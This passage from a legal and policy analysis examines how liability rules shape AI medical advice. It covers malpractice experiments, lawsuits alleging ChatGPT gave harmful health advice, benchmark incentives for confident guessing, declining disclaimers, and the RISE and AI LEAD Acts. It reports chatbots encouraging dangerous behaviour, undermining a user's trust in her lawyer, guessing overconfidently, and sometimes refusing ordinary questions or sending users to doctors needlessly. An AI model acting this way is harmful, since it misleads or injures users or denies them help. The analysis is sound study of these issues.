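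| What the hospital does | Patients who sue | Patients who accept $75,000 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 30 | 0 | $12 million |
| Apologizes but offers nothing | 45 | 0 | $18 million |
| Explains and offers compensation | 5 | 95 | $9.1 million |

The disclosure program saves money here because 30 patients would have sued anyway. If fewer than 23 would have sued, silence would be cheaper. AI developers are probably in that position, since many people who follow a chatbot's bad advice never discover that it was wrong. A developer that contacted everyone its chatbot had misinformed about a drug would alert most of them to a claim they didn't know they had. The Michigan results therefore give developers little financial reason to copy the program for errors that users can't detect, but more reason to copy it for injuries that users already blame on the chatbot.

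### Defensive medicine

Malpractice law can also lead doctors to order tests mainly to protect themselves, a practice called defensive medicine. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, measured it in the US military health system, where active-duty patients can't sue over negligent care at military facilities but their family members can. They also used the closure of base hospitals, which pushed patients into civilian care, where everyone can sue. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

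A chatbot that tells users to see a doctor about everything is doing the equivalent of ordering unnecessary tests. This advice costs the developer almost nothing, but users pay for the appointments or learn to ignore the advice. A competence standard can discourage it only if courts also treat needless referrals as poor advice. Courts are unlikely to do so often, because people rarely sue over a wasted appointment.

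### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

There are not yet enough verdicts to show how juries treat doctors who follow or reject AI advice, so researchers have run experiments with members of the public. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist used AI, whether the AI caught the abnormality, and whether participants learned its error rate. The table, based on figures from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

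| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors were much harsher on a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had caught than on one who worked without AI. Telling jurors the AI's error rates largely removed that difference in the brain bleed case but did much less in the cancer case. The researchers suggest that reminding jurors that the AI is imperfect makes them more tolerant of human mistakes.

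Another explanation is that both error rates happened to favor the defense. If only 1% of an AI's all-clear results are wrong, a bleed that it also missed was probably hard to see. If half its alarms are false, a doctor has some reason to doubt one. Ignoring an alarm might look worse if only 5% were false, but the experiment tested only one value of each rate. Publishing an error rate may therefore help either the plaintiff or the defense, depending on the rate.

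Whether the radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects how people judge liability. In a 2026 experiment with 282 participants, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. The share fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a double reading would also help when the AI misses the abnormality.

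Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, told Penn State that radiologists now have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because it will count against them if they disagree and are wrong. Patients then undergo follow-up tests they don't need. This is another example of defensive medicine, and the software's false alarms add to it.

Decisions about treatment may work differently. Legal scholars had predicted that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because departing from standard care is risky. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia et al., 2021) reported an experiment that cast doubt on that prediction, and *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane et al., 2026) repeated it in the United States and Germany. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed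 by a chemotherapy dose and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have chosen that dose.

The 1,202 Americans gave an average rating of 5.45 to a doctor who accepted the AI's recommendation of a standard dose, and 4.74 to one who rejected it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the averages were 5.16 for accepting it and 5.03 for rejecting it, which Tacconelli and colleagues treat as equivalent. The 248 German doctors also saw little difference between accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice. Their views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

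Participants in all these experiments read short summaries, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and then deliberate, which could weaken or strengthen the effects. Still, the radiology results give doctors and their insurers a reason to demand error rates from developers. A radiologist who dismisses an alarm will be in a stronger position if the developer has already published a figure showing that such alarms are often false. The same figures could hurt a doctor who ignored them. If a manual lists a 15% miss rate for dangerous drug combinations in kidney patients, a patient's lawyer will ask why nobody rechecked the prescription.

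### Lawsuits that treat ChatGPT as an unlicensed doctor

Patients who consult a chatbot directly have no doctor to sue, and some now argue that the developer itself practiced medicine. Scott Winters, the Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT for his pulmonary embolism, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on July 22, 2026. Winters says he had serious symptoms for six weeks and ChatGPT misattributed them. According to FindLaw, it allegedly encouraged him to keep resting, telling him that his "recliner-based micro-recovery is exactly what’s buying your future." One of his doctors allegedly said that the immobility had caused the clot.

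Quartz (2026) reports that Winters's suit makes eight claims, including negligence and the unauthorized practice of medicine. He also wants a court order suspending ChatGPT Health, which invites people to upload their medical records. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT isn't designed to stand in for a health care provider (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026).

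The parents of Sam, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, brought a similar suit in May. They allege that ChatGPT suggested Xanax, a sedative, when Sam felt sick from kratom, a plant-based drug, instead of telling him to get medical help (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose*). He died after combining the two with alcohol. Earlier versions had sometimes refused his questions about drugs, but his parents allege that GPT-4o remembered his drug use and tailored its suggestions to it. OpenAI said that Sam had used a version no longer available and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

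According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, the parents, like Winters, accuse OpenAI of the "unlicensed practice of medicine", as well as defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs base a claim on a defendant's violation of another law.

A professional standard would change the argument in both cases. In a failure-to-warn claim, OpenAI can point to its notices that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Under a professional standard, the jury would ask what a competent clinician would have done on reading the same messages. A clinician might have asked about breathlessness, or told someone who had mixed sedating drugs to get emergency help. A general notice wouldn't help jurors answer that question, but they could check the chat log to see whether ChatGPT did either.

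Plaintiffs have also tried this argument over legal advice. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer accuses OpenAI of practicing law without a license. National Law Review reports that ChatGPT allegedly told a woman that her lawyer's correct advice about a settlement was an attempt to manipulate her, and generated more than 44 court filings. But a malpractice standard would do little to help Nippon Life, because it was the woman's opponent and lawyers ordinarily owe their professional duties to clients, not opponents.

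### License laws and Utah's prescribing pilot

States have begun to restrict chatbots that pose as professionals. California's AB 489 prohibits AI systems from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Nevada bars companies from presenting AI as able to provide professional mental health care, and Illinois allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy.

These laws target a serious form of overclaiming, because a fake credential gives users a reason to trust every answer. But a chatbot can comply by saying it isn't a doctor and still give a confident wrong answer about verapamil. The laws regulate who the chatbot appears to be and leave the reliability of its advice to other rules.

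Utah, by contrast, is experimenting with letting AI do work that normally requires a license. Under an exemption program for new technology, the state allows Doctronic's software to renew prescriptions for stable, chronic conditions without a doctor. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, thinks the software meets the FDA's definition of a medical device, but Utah and the company say that prescribing is part of medical practice, which states regulate. The FDA had not commented publicly by April.

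A bill in Congress would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval, but it hadn't left committee by April. Bressman thinks its existence suggests that the law is unsettled until the bill passes. Similar pilots were due to follow anyway.

Bressman wants a national licensing system for clinical AI instead of separate state experiments. It would define the skills a clinical AI needs, test the AI for invented facts and excessive agreement with users, and monitor it after approval. He compares the present situation to American medicine before 1910, when a report on the uneven quality of medical schools led to common standards.

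### Should AI advice meet a professional standard?

In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, Etkin and Joralemon argue for a clinical benchmark. Doctors can't prescribe illegal drugs, but they can counsel patients who take them, and professional bodies encourage this. A chatbot held to a similar principle would answer a question about a dangerous drug combination, refuse to help manufacture a drug, and refer users to addiction specialists. Refusing every question about drugs would fail this standard because it would send people to worse sources.

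A professional standard gives developers a reason to have their chatbots admit doubt in the conversation itself, when doing so helps the user. A chatbot would be more likely to meet the standard by asking for a medication list, or by saying that no dose conversion exists, than by attaching the same caution to every answer. The standard would also protect a developer whose system gave competent advice that turned out badly.

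Etkin and Joralemon acknowledge that malpractice standards don't currently apply to algorithms, because no algorithm is a licensed professional. But the lack of a license may not rule out a professional standard of care. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman became paralyzed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no license to practice medicine. New York's highest court held that the missing license didn't prove negligence, but that he had to exercise the skill and care of those who treated patients lawfully. A court could apply the same reasoning to a company whose product gives personal medical advice, although the chiropractor, unlike the company, was a person who had chosen to treat that patient.

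The lack of a professional relationship is harder to overcome. A doctor normally owes a professional duty to someone they have accepted as a patient, whom they can examine and see again. OpenAI's staff don't know that a particular conversation is happening. Plaintiffs will reply that a chatbot that remembers a user's history and tailors its advice accordingly acts much more like a doctor than a medical encyclopedia does. On that view, its inability to examine users would be a reason to refer them to a doctor sooner.

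Courts would also have to decide what to compare a chatbot's advice with. There is no settled custom for chatbots, and if judges compared them only with each other, a mistake that every developer's system made might count as acceptable. Comparing them with doctors avoids that problem but may set too high a standard for a system that receives only text. Competence tests like those Bressman proposes could supply a standard if regulators update them as the systems improve.

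A professional standard would do less to encourage disclosure outside the conversation. Doctors generally have no duty to publish their error rates, so a developer could meet the standard in its answers while keeping its test results private. Users injured by a reasonable mistake would also receive nothing, whereas strict liability might compensate them. Each claim would depend on one conversation, so each could require its own medical experts, which few people with minor injuries could afford.

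The most serious objection is that developers can try to avoid the standard by denying that they give advice. A system that asks careful questions looks more like a professional, so its developer might remove the questions to reduce its liability. Doximity's *What Happens When Chatbots Give Medical Advice?*, a physician's essay on the Winters case, warns that companies might block health information, restrict it to doctors, or attach an alert to everything. So far, companies have done the opposite in their products. Etkin and Joralemon report that the share of AI responses with medical disclaimers fell from 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025, even as OpenAI kept saying publicly that ChatGPT doesn't replace medical care.

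Courts could reduce the incentive to disclaim by looking at what the system does for the user. If ChatGPT interprets someone's symptoms and recommends rest, a disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't make that general information. Developers could still avoid the duty by refusing to give personal medical advice, and some users would then lose help they can't get elsewhere.

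## How liability reaches the model's own expressions of confidence

A liability rule can change the tone of a chatbot's answers only by changing how developers train and test their models. Training and testing now tend to favor confident answers.

### Why models sound surer than they should

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns the statistical patterns of a huge collection of text. In post-training, the developer refines its behavior, often to reduce false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that both stages contribute to confident errors. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI.

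Pretraining would produce errors even if the training text contained none. To generate only true statements, a model must in effect tell them from plausible false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on that yes-or-no task. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

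Post-training could teach a model to express uncertainty, but most benchmarks discourage this by awarding one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues imagine a Model A that signals uncertainty and never invents anything, and a similar Model B that always guesses. Model B scores higher because some of its guesses are right, so a developer that competes on benchmarks has a reason to build Model B.

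The researchers want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because a few extra tests for invented facts wouldn't outweigh those benchmarks. If a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost three, and declining to answer scored zero, guessing would improve a model's expected score only when it was more than 75% likely to be right.

Users may also push developers toward confident answers. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, describes how fluent wording and a confident tone lead people to overestimate a model's reliability. People also tend to trust answers with references, even fabricated ones. Developers use people's ratings of answers in post-training, so raters who mistake confidence for accuracy will teach the model to sound confident. But this evidence is about trust and doesn't show how often people choose a confident answer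 over a candid one.

### Can a model tell which of its answers are wrong?

A developer can train a model to express doubt in the right places only if something in the model distinguishes its good answers from its bad ones. Recent measurements of whether models can make this distinction have had mixed results.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested how well models' stated confidence matched their accuracy on 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Two models did better than the human tester. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models weren't always better calibrated. A short multiple-choice test may be a poor guide to how well calibrated models are in long conversations about someone's symptoms.

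A model that is calibrated on average may still not show users which answers to check. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that rescaling models' confidence scores made them much closer to the true success rate. But the rescaled scores predicted which programs would fail barely better than the average success rate did. On a scale from 0 (no improvement over that average) to 1 (perfect prediction), most models were near 0, and the largest values were about 0.01 to 0.02.

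Results were more hopeful on multiple-choice questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 63.7% of four-option questions correctly, and a confidence score for each answer predicted its errors. When researchers let the model skip questions, it mostly skipped those where its confidence was low. Confidence predicted skipping about ten times as strongly as alternatives such as the question's difficulty. GPT-4o is an old model, but the result weakens any general defense that a developer cannot know which answers to doubt.

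More capable models don't necessarily give safer advice. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations from four countries in the Global South and rated roughly one in five health conversations high-risk. The rating reflects the potential for harm, not the rate of errors. Safety didn't improve as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means the model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, adds that the model shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates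 Its Model Spec*, thinks the new version is much like the old one in practice.

OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Spec. The Spec also covers topics such as personality and conflicting instructions, so an overall score wouldn't show how often a model is honest about uncertainty.

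If ChatGPT answers confidently despite its own low confidence score, a plaintiff can cite a public commitment of this kind to argue that OpenAI fell short of its own standard. OpenAI already considers liability when it writes the document, since the OpenAI (2025) version listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Disclaimers have become rarer in AI models' medical answers, as Etkin and Joralemon note, although fear of lawsuits might be expected to make them more common. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released from 2022 to 2025 on 500 common patient questions, asking each three times. It counted answers with a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The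 share fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. In answers about medical images, it fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025.

The 2022 baseline is weak because it rests on one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medication safety and drug interactions. Even before the decline, someone who asked it about Paxlovid and verapamil would almost never have seen a disclaimer.

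The rate of disclaimers also depends heavily on how they are defined. Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to consult a doctor, and they found no disclaimers in answers about mammograms from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of children's hip X-rays, found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers, 76.8% of Gemini's and 60.0% of Claude's. Its sample disclaimer included a statement that the child's medical team must review the image. Differences in wording, prompts and model versions probably account for much of the gap between the two studies.

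*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models and found that only 11% included a disclaimer, while 85% recommended consulting a professional. Twenty-one models gave disclaimers in fewer than 2% of their answers, but Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one in 91%. Mental health answers already had more disclaimers than most other medical answers in the earlier study, so the 11% isn't evidence that disclaimers have recovered since 2025.

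Models in *Curbside Chatbots* recommended consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers. Because this advice appears in nearly every answer, patients can't use it to judge which answers to doubt. The old disclaimers may not have helped them do this either. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten fictional eye emergencies to test whether disclaimers were more common where answers were harmful, and found almost no correlation for DeepSeek R1.

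Nobody outside the companies knows why disclaimers declined. Plausibly, a line such as "AI can make mistakes" at the edge of the screen gives similar legal protection without interrupting the answer. Legal caution may also affect the advice itself. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a healthcare experiment, found that a chatbot for patients was very cautious about medications but tended to encourage diagnostic tests. That pattern fits a developer's interest in limiting its legal exposure, since patients and the health system pay for the tests, but it also fits a sincere wish to protect patients from risky drugs.

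### How users respond to stated doubt

Candor about uncertainty reduces harm only if people act on it. In the most relevant experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions and, in most conditions, answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right, though they still accepted some of the wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

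Longer general warnings about AI seem less useful. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) divided 500 people into five groups. One group saw a generic disclaimer, and the others read cards explaining the risks of language models. Some cards were specific to health, and some explained why errors occur. The cards reduced trust moderately (by 0.45 standard deviations), and the health-specific ones reduced it further.

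But the cards didn't make people more confident overall in deciding when to rely on AI. Participants who knew more about AI gained confidence, while those less inclined to analytical thinking lost it. Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes after scripted conversations, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have caught more errors. The cards were more informative than boilerplate, but like boilerplate they didn't indicate which particular answer to doubt.

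According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can increase trust even when the sources barely support the claim. If a court gave a developer credit for adding references without asking whether they supported the answer, it could make overconfidence worse.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

General warnings have helped OpenAI win a lawsuit. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint, and it falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in 2023 for defamation, which means harming someone's reputation with a false statement of fact. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes his suit as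 apparently the first to allege defamation by a chatbot.

On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia granted OpenAI summary judgment. She found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position couldn't have taken ChatGPT's output as fact. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes her as observing that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it can be inaccurate. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that the journalist also admitted he hadn't believed the output.

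Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host’s Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025) reports another reason the judge gave. Walters is a public figure, so he had to show actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. OpenAI's general admissions that ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes did it little harm, because they didn't show that it knew this statement was false.

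Walters compared OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who says she doesn't know whether a rumor is true and then repeats it. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he objected to letting "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" defeat liability. His objection would be stronger in a case where the reader believed the rumor. People who sue over bad medical advice were usually hurt because they believed it, so *Walters* should help developers less against them. The decision also comes from a single trial court and doesn't bind other courts. Still, it gives developers a reason to keep a general notice, which helped OpenAI win and barely reduces use.

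### What candor costs under four rules

An example with invented figures shows how the legal rule changes the developer's choice. A chatbot answers one type of question wrongly 20% of the time, and each wrong answer that a user follows causes a loss of 1,000. Users ignore a boilerplate warning, so the expected harm is 200 per answer. If the developer instead trains the chatbot to give calibrated answers, users catch half the errors and the expected harm falls to 100. But some users switch to a chatbot that sounds more confident, which costs the developer 30 per answer.

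The table shows the developer's cost per answer, including damages and lost use.

| Rule | Boilerplate warning | Calibrated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn, if boilerplate defeats the claim | 0 | 30 |
| Learned intermediary, if the developer warned the professional | 0 | 30 |
| Professional standard of care, if a calibrated answer meets it and boilerplate doesn't | 200 | 30 |
| Strict liability with full compensation | 200 | 130 |

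Calibrated answers reduce the combined loss to users and the developer from 200 to 130 under every rule, but the developer has a reason to give them only under a professional standard or strict liability. When boilerplate defeats every claim, the developer loses nothing by guessing confidently, just as Model B loses nothing by guessing on a benchmark that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

### Changing the assumptions

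Courts won't always accept boilerplate. If they reject it in more than 15% of cases, relying on it costs the developer more than 30 per answer, and calibrated answers become cheaper even in the first row. The threshold would be lower if every developer had to be candid, because unhappy users would have no overconfident competitor to switch to. If lost use fell to 10, for example, the threshold would fall to 5%.

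Many injured users will never sue, so the developer will compensate only part of the harm it is liable for. Under a professional standard, calibrated answers are still in the developer's financial interest if that share exceeds 15%. Under strict liability, the share must exceed 30%, because the developer continues to pay for errors that users miss. A professional standard therefore gives developers a stronger incentive to calibrate answers when claims are rare.

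If users ignore the stated doubt, a calibrated answer would cost the developer 230 instead of 200 under strict liability, so the developer wouldn't give one. Under a professional standard, a calibrated answer would still cost it 30 instead of 200, so it would add expressions of doubt that help nobody. Courts could prevent this by asking whether the wording would have led an ordinary user to check the answer.

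The second row may underestimate what hospitals would pay for calibrated software. Doctors who face malpractice claims over the errors they miss have a reason to want it. If it saved a hospital 100 per answer in damages, the hospital could afford to pay up to 100 more per answer, and the developer's loss of 30 could become a profit. The hospital would pay less for the software if competent doctors would also have missed most of those errors, because it wouldn't be liable for them.

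The developer can also refuse to answer. Suppose each refusal costs it 100 in lost use. It would still choose boilerplate under the first two rules and calibrated answers under a professional standard. Under strict liability, however, a calibrated answer costs 130, more than a refusal, so the developer would refuse every question. Users would lose the 80% of answers that were right and would be unlikely to recover damages for that loss.

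Refusing only the most doubtful questions can avoid this outcome. Suppose the chatbot would answer 20 out of 100 questions wrongly. It refuses 20 questions, which removes 10 of the wrong answers, and gives calibrated answers to the other 80. Users catch 5 of the 10 remaining errors. The developer loses 2,000 from refusals and 2,400 from other lost use, and pays 5,000 in damages. The total cost is 94 per question, slightly less than if the chatbot refused every question.

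If the model's confidence did not help predict which answers were wrong, the 20 refusals would be no better than random. They would prevent only 4 errors, and users would catch half of the other 16. The cost would rise to 124 per question, and the developer would again refuse every question. Under strict liability, whether people get an answer can therefore depend on how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

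## Bills and directives on AI liability

One bill in the US Congress, the RISE Act, would shield AI developers from some lawsuits if they published their systems' weaknesses, while another, the AI LEAD Act, would make developers easier to sue. The European Union has already adopted a directive that imposes strict liability for defective software and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

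### What developers would publish under the RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (S. 2081) in June 2025. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer must provide three documents:

- a public model card, which covers training data sources, test methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards against errors;
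- a public model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the model's behavior;
- clear and conspicuous documentation for professionals, which describes known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses.

The model specification includes the hidden prompt that a model receives before a user's first question and the guidance given to the human raters whose feedback trains it. If a developer told raters to prefer confident answers, a hospital could find that out before buying the software. The developer may redact trade secrets unrelated to safety but must justify each redaction in writing.

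Failure modes are the most useful information for a doctor deciding which answers to check, and developers don't have to publish them. The model card must describe limitations, but a developer could put the 15% miss rate for kidney patients in the documentation for professionals and describe the problem in more general terms in the card.

A learned professional needs a license, certification or other government authorization, owes clients a duty of care, and exercises independent judgment when using tools. Doctors and lawyers qualify, but most programmers don't. People who use a chatbot directly aren't covered, so the bill wouldn't affect the Raines' lawsuit or most of the other ChatGPT cases.

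The RISE Act's immunity, where it applies, would be broader than the learned-intermediary rule. That rule protects a drug maker only from claims that it failed to warn the patient, but the Act would also block claims that an AI developer designed its software badly. It would cover false or incomplete output even if a reasonable developer could have foreseen the harm. It would also block suits by people who aren't the professional's clients. For example, if an engineer used AI to design a footbridge that collapsed, an injured pedestrian couldn't sue the developer.

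The bill's definition of "error" also includes any failure at a task that the product "expressly or implicitly represents itself as capable of performing". A developer that carelessly exaggerated what its software could do might therefore keep its immunity. The developer would lose that immunity for recklessness or willful misconduct, and people could still sue for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

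### Measuring disclosure against competitors

A model card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so a vague card would meet the standard if every developer published vague cards. In negligence law, following industry custom is not by itself a defense, as *The T.J. Hooper*, the case of the tugboat without a radio, shows.

This standard could also improve disclosure over time. If one company began publishing error rates by patient group, its competitors would have to do the same or risk losing their immunity. A company that already had good results would have a commercial reason to go first. But the bill doesn't specify whether a developer must match the best of its peers or only the average, and the average would rise slowly. Under either reading, developers would have no legal reason to publish information that all of them preferred to hide.

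### The 30-day clock

The RISE Act gives a developer 30 days to update its documents after it deploys a new version or "discovers a new and material failure mode". Because the second trigger is discovery, a developer doesn't have to report a flaw it hasn't found. In an ordinary failure-to-warn case, by contrast, courts treat a company as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed.

Suppose a drug-interaction checker has a flaw that injures 10 patients a month for six months, and doctors who knew about it could prevent half the injuries. The developer's original documents met the bill's requirements.

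| What the developer does | Patients injured | Injuries it could be sued over |
|---|---|---|
| Never looks for the flaw | 60 | 0 |
| Finds it after one month and publishes it immediately | 35 | 0 |
| Finds it after one month and publishes it 30 days later | 40 | 0 |
| Finds it after one month and never publishes it | 60 | 20 |

The bill gives a developer that knows about the flaw a good reason to disclose it, because staying silent could add to its liability and publishing would not. It gives no reason to look for the flaw or to publish before the deadline. A developer that replaced its model every four weeks could publish each version's weaknesses after users had moved to the next one.

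The last row is based on the most natural reading of the bill, in which a developer that misses an update loses immunity only for the harm that the update would have prevented. VentureBeat (2025) says the shield disappears if a developer misses the deadline, but under the bill, the failure to update must also cause a harm. Plaintiffs could argue for a tougher reading, in which a developer with an outdated card doesn't qualify for immunity in the first place, because another clause requires developers to "continuously" maintain the card and the specification.

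The recklessness exception could also increase a developer's liability for staying silent. If a court decided that it was reckless to keep selling the checker without mentioning the flaw, the developer might be liable for all 50 injuries after the discovery. But recklessness generally means ignoring a serious risk that one is aware of, so a company that has written down its suspicions is more exposed than one that never formed any. The peer standard is the best protection against deliberate ignorance, because a developer that tested much less than its competitors would have trouble producing an equally rigorous card.

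### Arguments about the RISE Act

Lummis's office argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that differing state rules discourage investment in AI for professionals, and that doctors and lawyers need to know what a tool can do before they rely on it. Under the bill, these professionals would remain responsible for checking the tool's output. The bill is narrower than the moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025. PYMNTS explains that it would override state law only on liability for professional use, and only for developers that meet its conditions.

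Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised Lummis's staff on the draft, wrote on X that his team "tentatively endorse[s]" it. VentureBeat reports his reservations that a company could keep its specification secret by giving up the immunity, that 30 days could be too long in a crisis, and that companies might redact too much.

The first and most serious reservation is that developers would choose immunity when they expected to save more in damages than disclosure would cost them. A company with an embarrassing specification, or one that rarely loses lawsuits, might choose secrecy, though the public may have the most to learn from such companies' disclosures.

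Tschider's criticism of the learned-intermediary rule applies here too. The RISE Act assumes that professionals can catch a model's errors if they have the right documents. When they can't, an injured patient has no claim against the developer, or against a doctor who took reasonable care. A patient could argue that a doctor who approves every recommendation isn't exercising independent judgment, and so isn't a "learned professional" as the bill defines the term. That argument could become the main way to overcome the developer's immunity.

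### The AI LEAD Act's warning claim

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act* (S. 2937) in September 2025. It classifies AI systems as products, which would end the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service for claims under the bill. Individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general could sue in federal court. The bill includes a finding that it doesn't implicate expressive speech, but Congress can't settle a First Amendment question with a finding.

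Its failure-to-warn claim closely follows the Restatement's, and the plaintiff must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A warning is adequate if a reasonably prudent person would have given it and it tells an ordinary user enough about the risks and safe use.

The plaintiff must also prove that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it, when the product "left the developer's control". This phrase is hard to apply to a chatbot that the developer hosts. When someone downloads a model's weights, that copy leaves the developer's control, so what the developer learns later doesn't count. But ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls or rents. If it never leaves OpenAI's control, a court might judge OpenAI by what it knew at the time of each answer, and OpenAI would have to warn about whatever it had learned by then. If a court instead decided that each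 version leaves OpenAI's control on release, OpenAI would not have to warn about later discoveries until it released the next version. The bill contains no separate duty to warn after the sale.

Developers wouldn't have to warn about risks that are open and obvious to an ordinary user. Courts would presume that a risk isn't obvious to users under 18. OpenAI could therefore argue that adults know chatbots make mistakes, but it would have to prove that a teenager should have known this.

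### Other routes to liability under the AI LEAD Act

A plaintiff could also sue over a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", for which the developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care". Plaintiffs have to prove what the developer knew only when they claim negligent failure to warn. They would probably argue that a missing warning can itself make a product defective, and that they therefore don't have to prove knowledge. Lanphear (2025) criticizes the bill for putting every kind of defect under this one heading, which leaves courts to decide what a defect in software is.

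Under the bill's warranty claim, a developer is liable if its product fails to match a "material, positive statement" about it and somebody is harmed. If a model card claims that a checker catches 98% of dangerous drug combinations, and an update reduces this to 90%, an injured user could sue for breach of warranty without proving carelessness. A statement that the checker misses 15% of combinations in kidney patients creates much less risk, because it doesn't promise good performance. Developers would therefore have reason to understate their accuracy, or to describe exactly what they measured, as in "On March 1, version 4 caught 490 of 500 test combinations."

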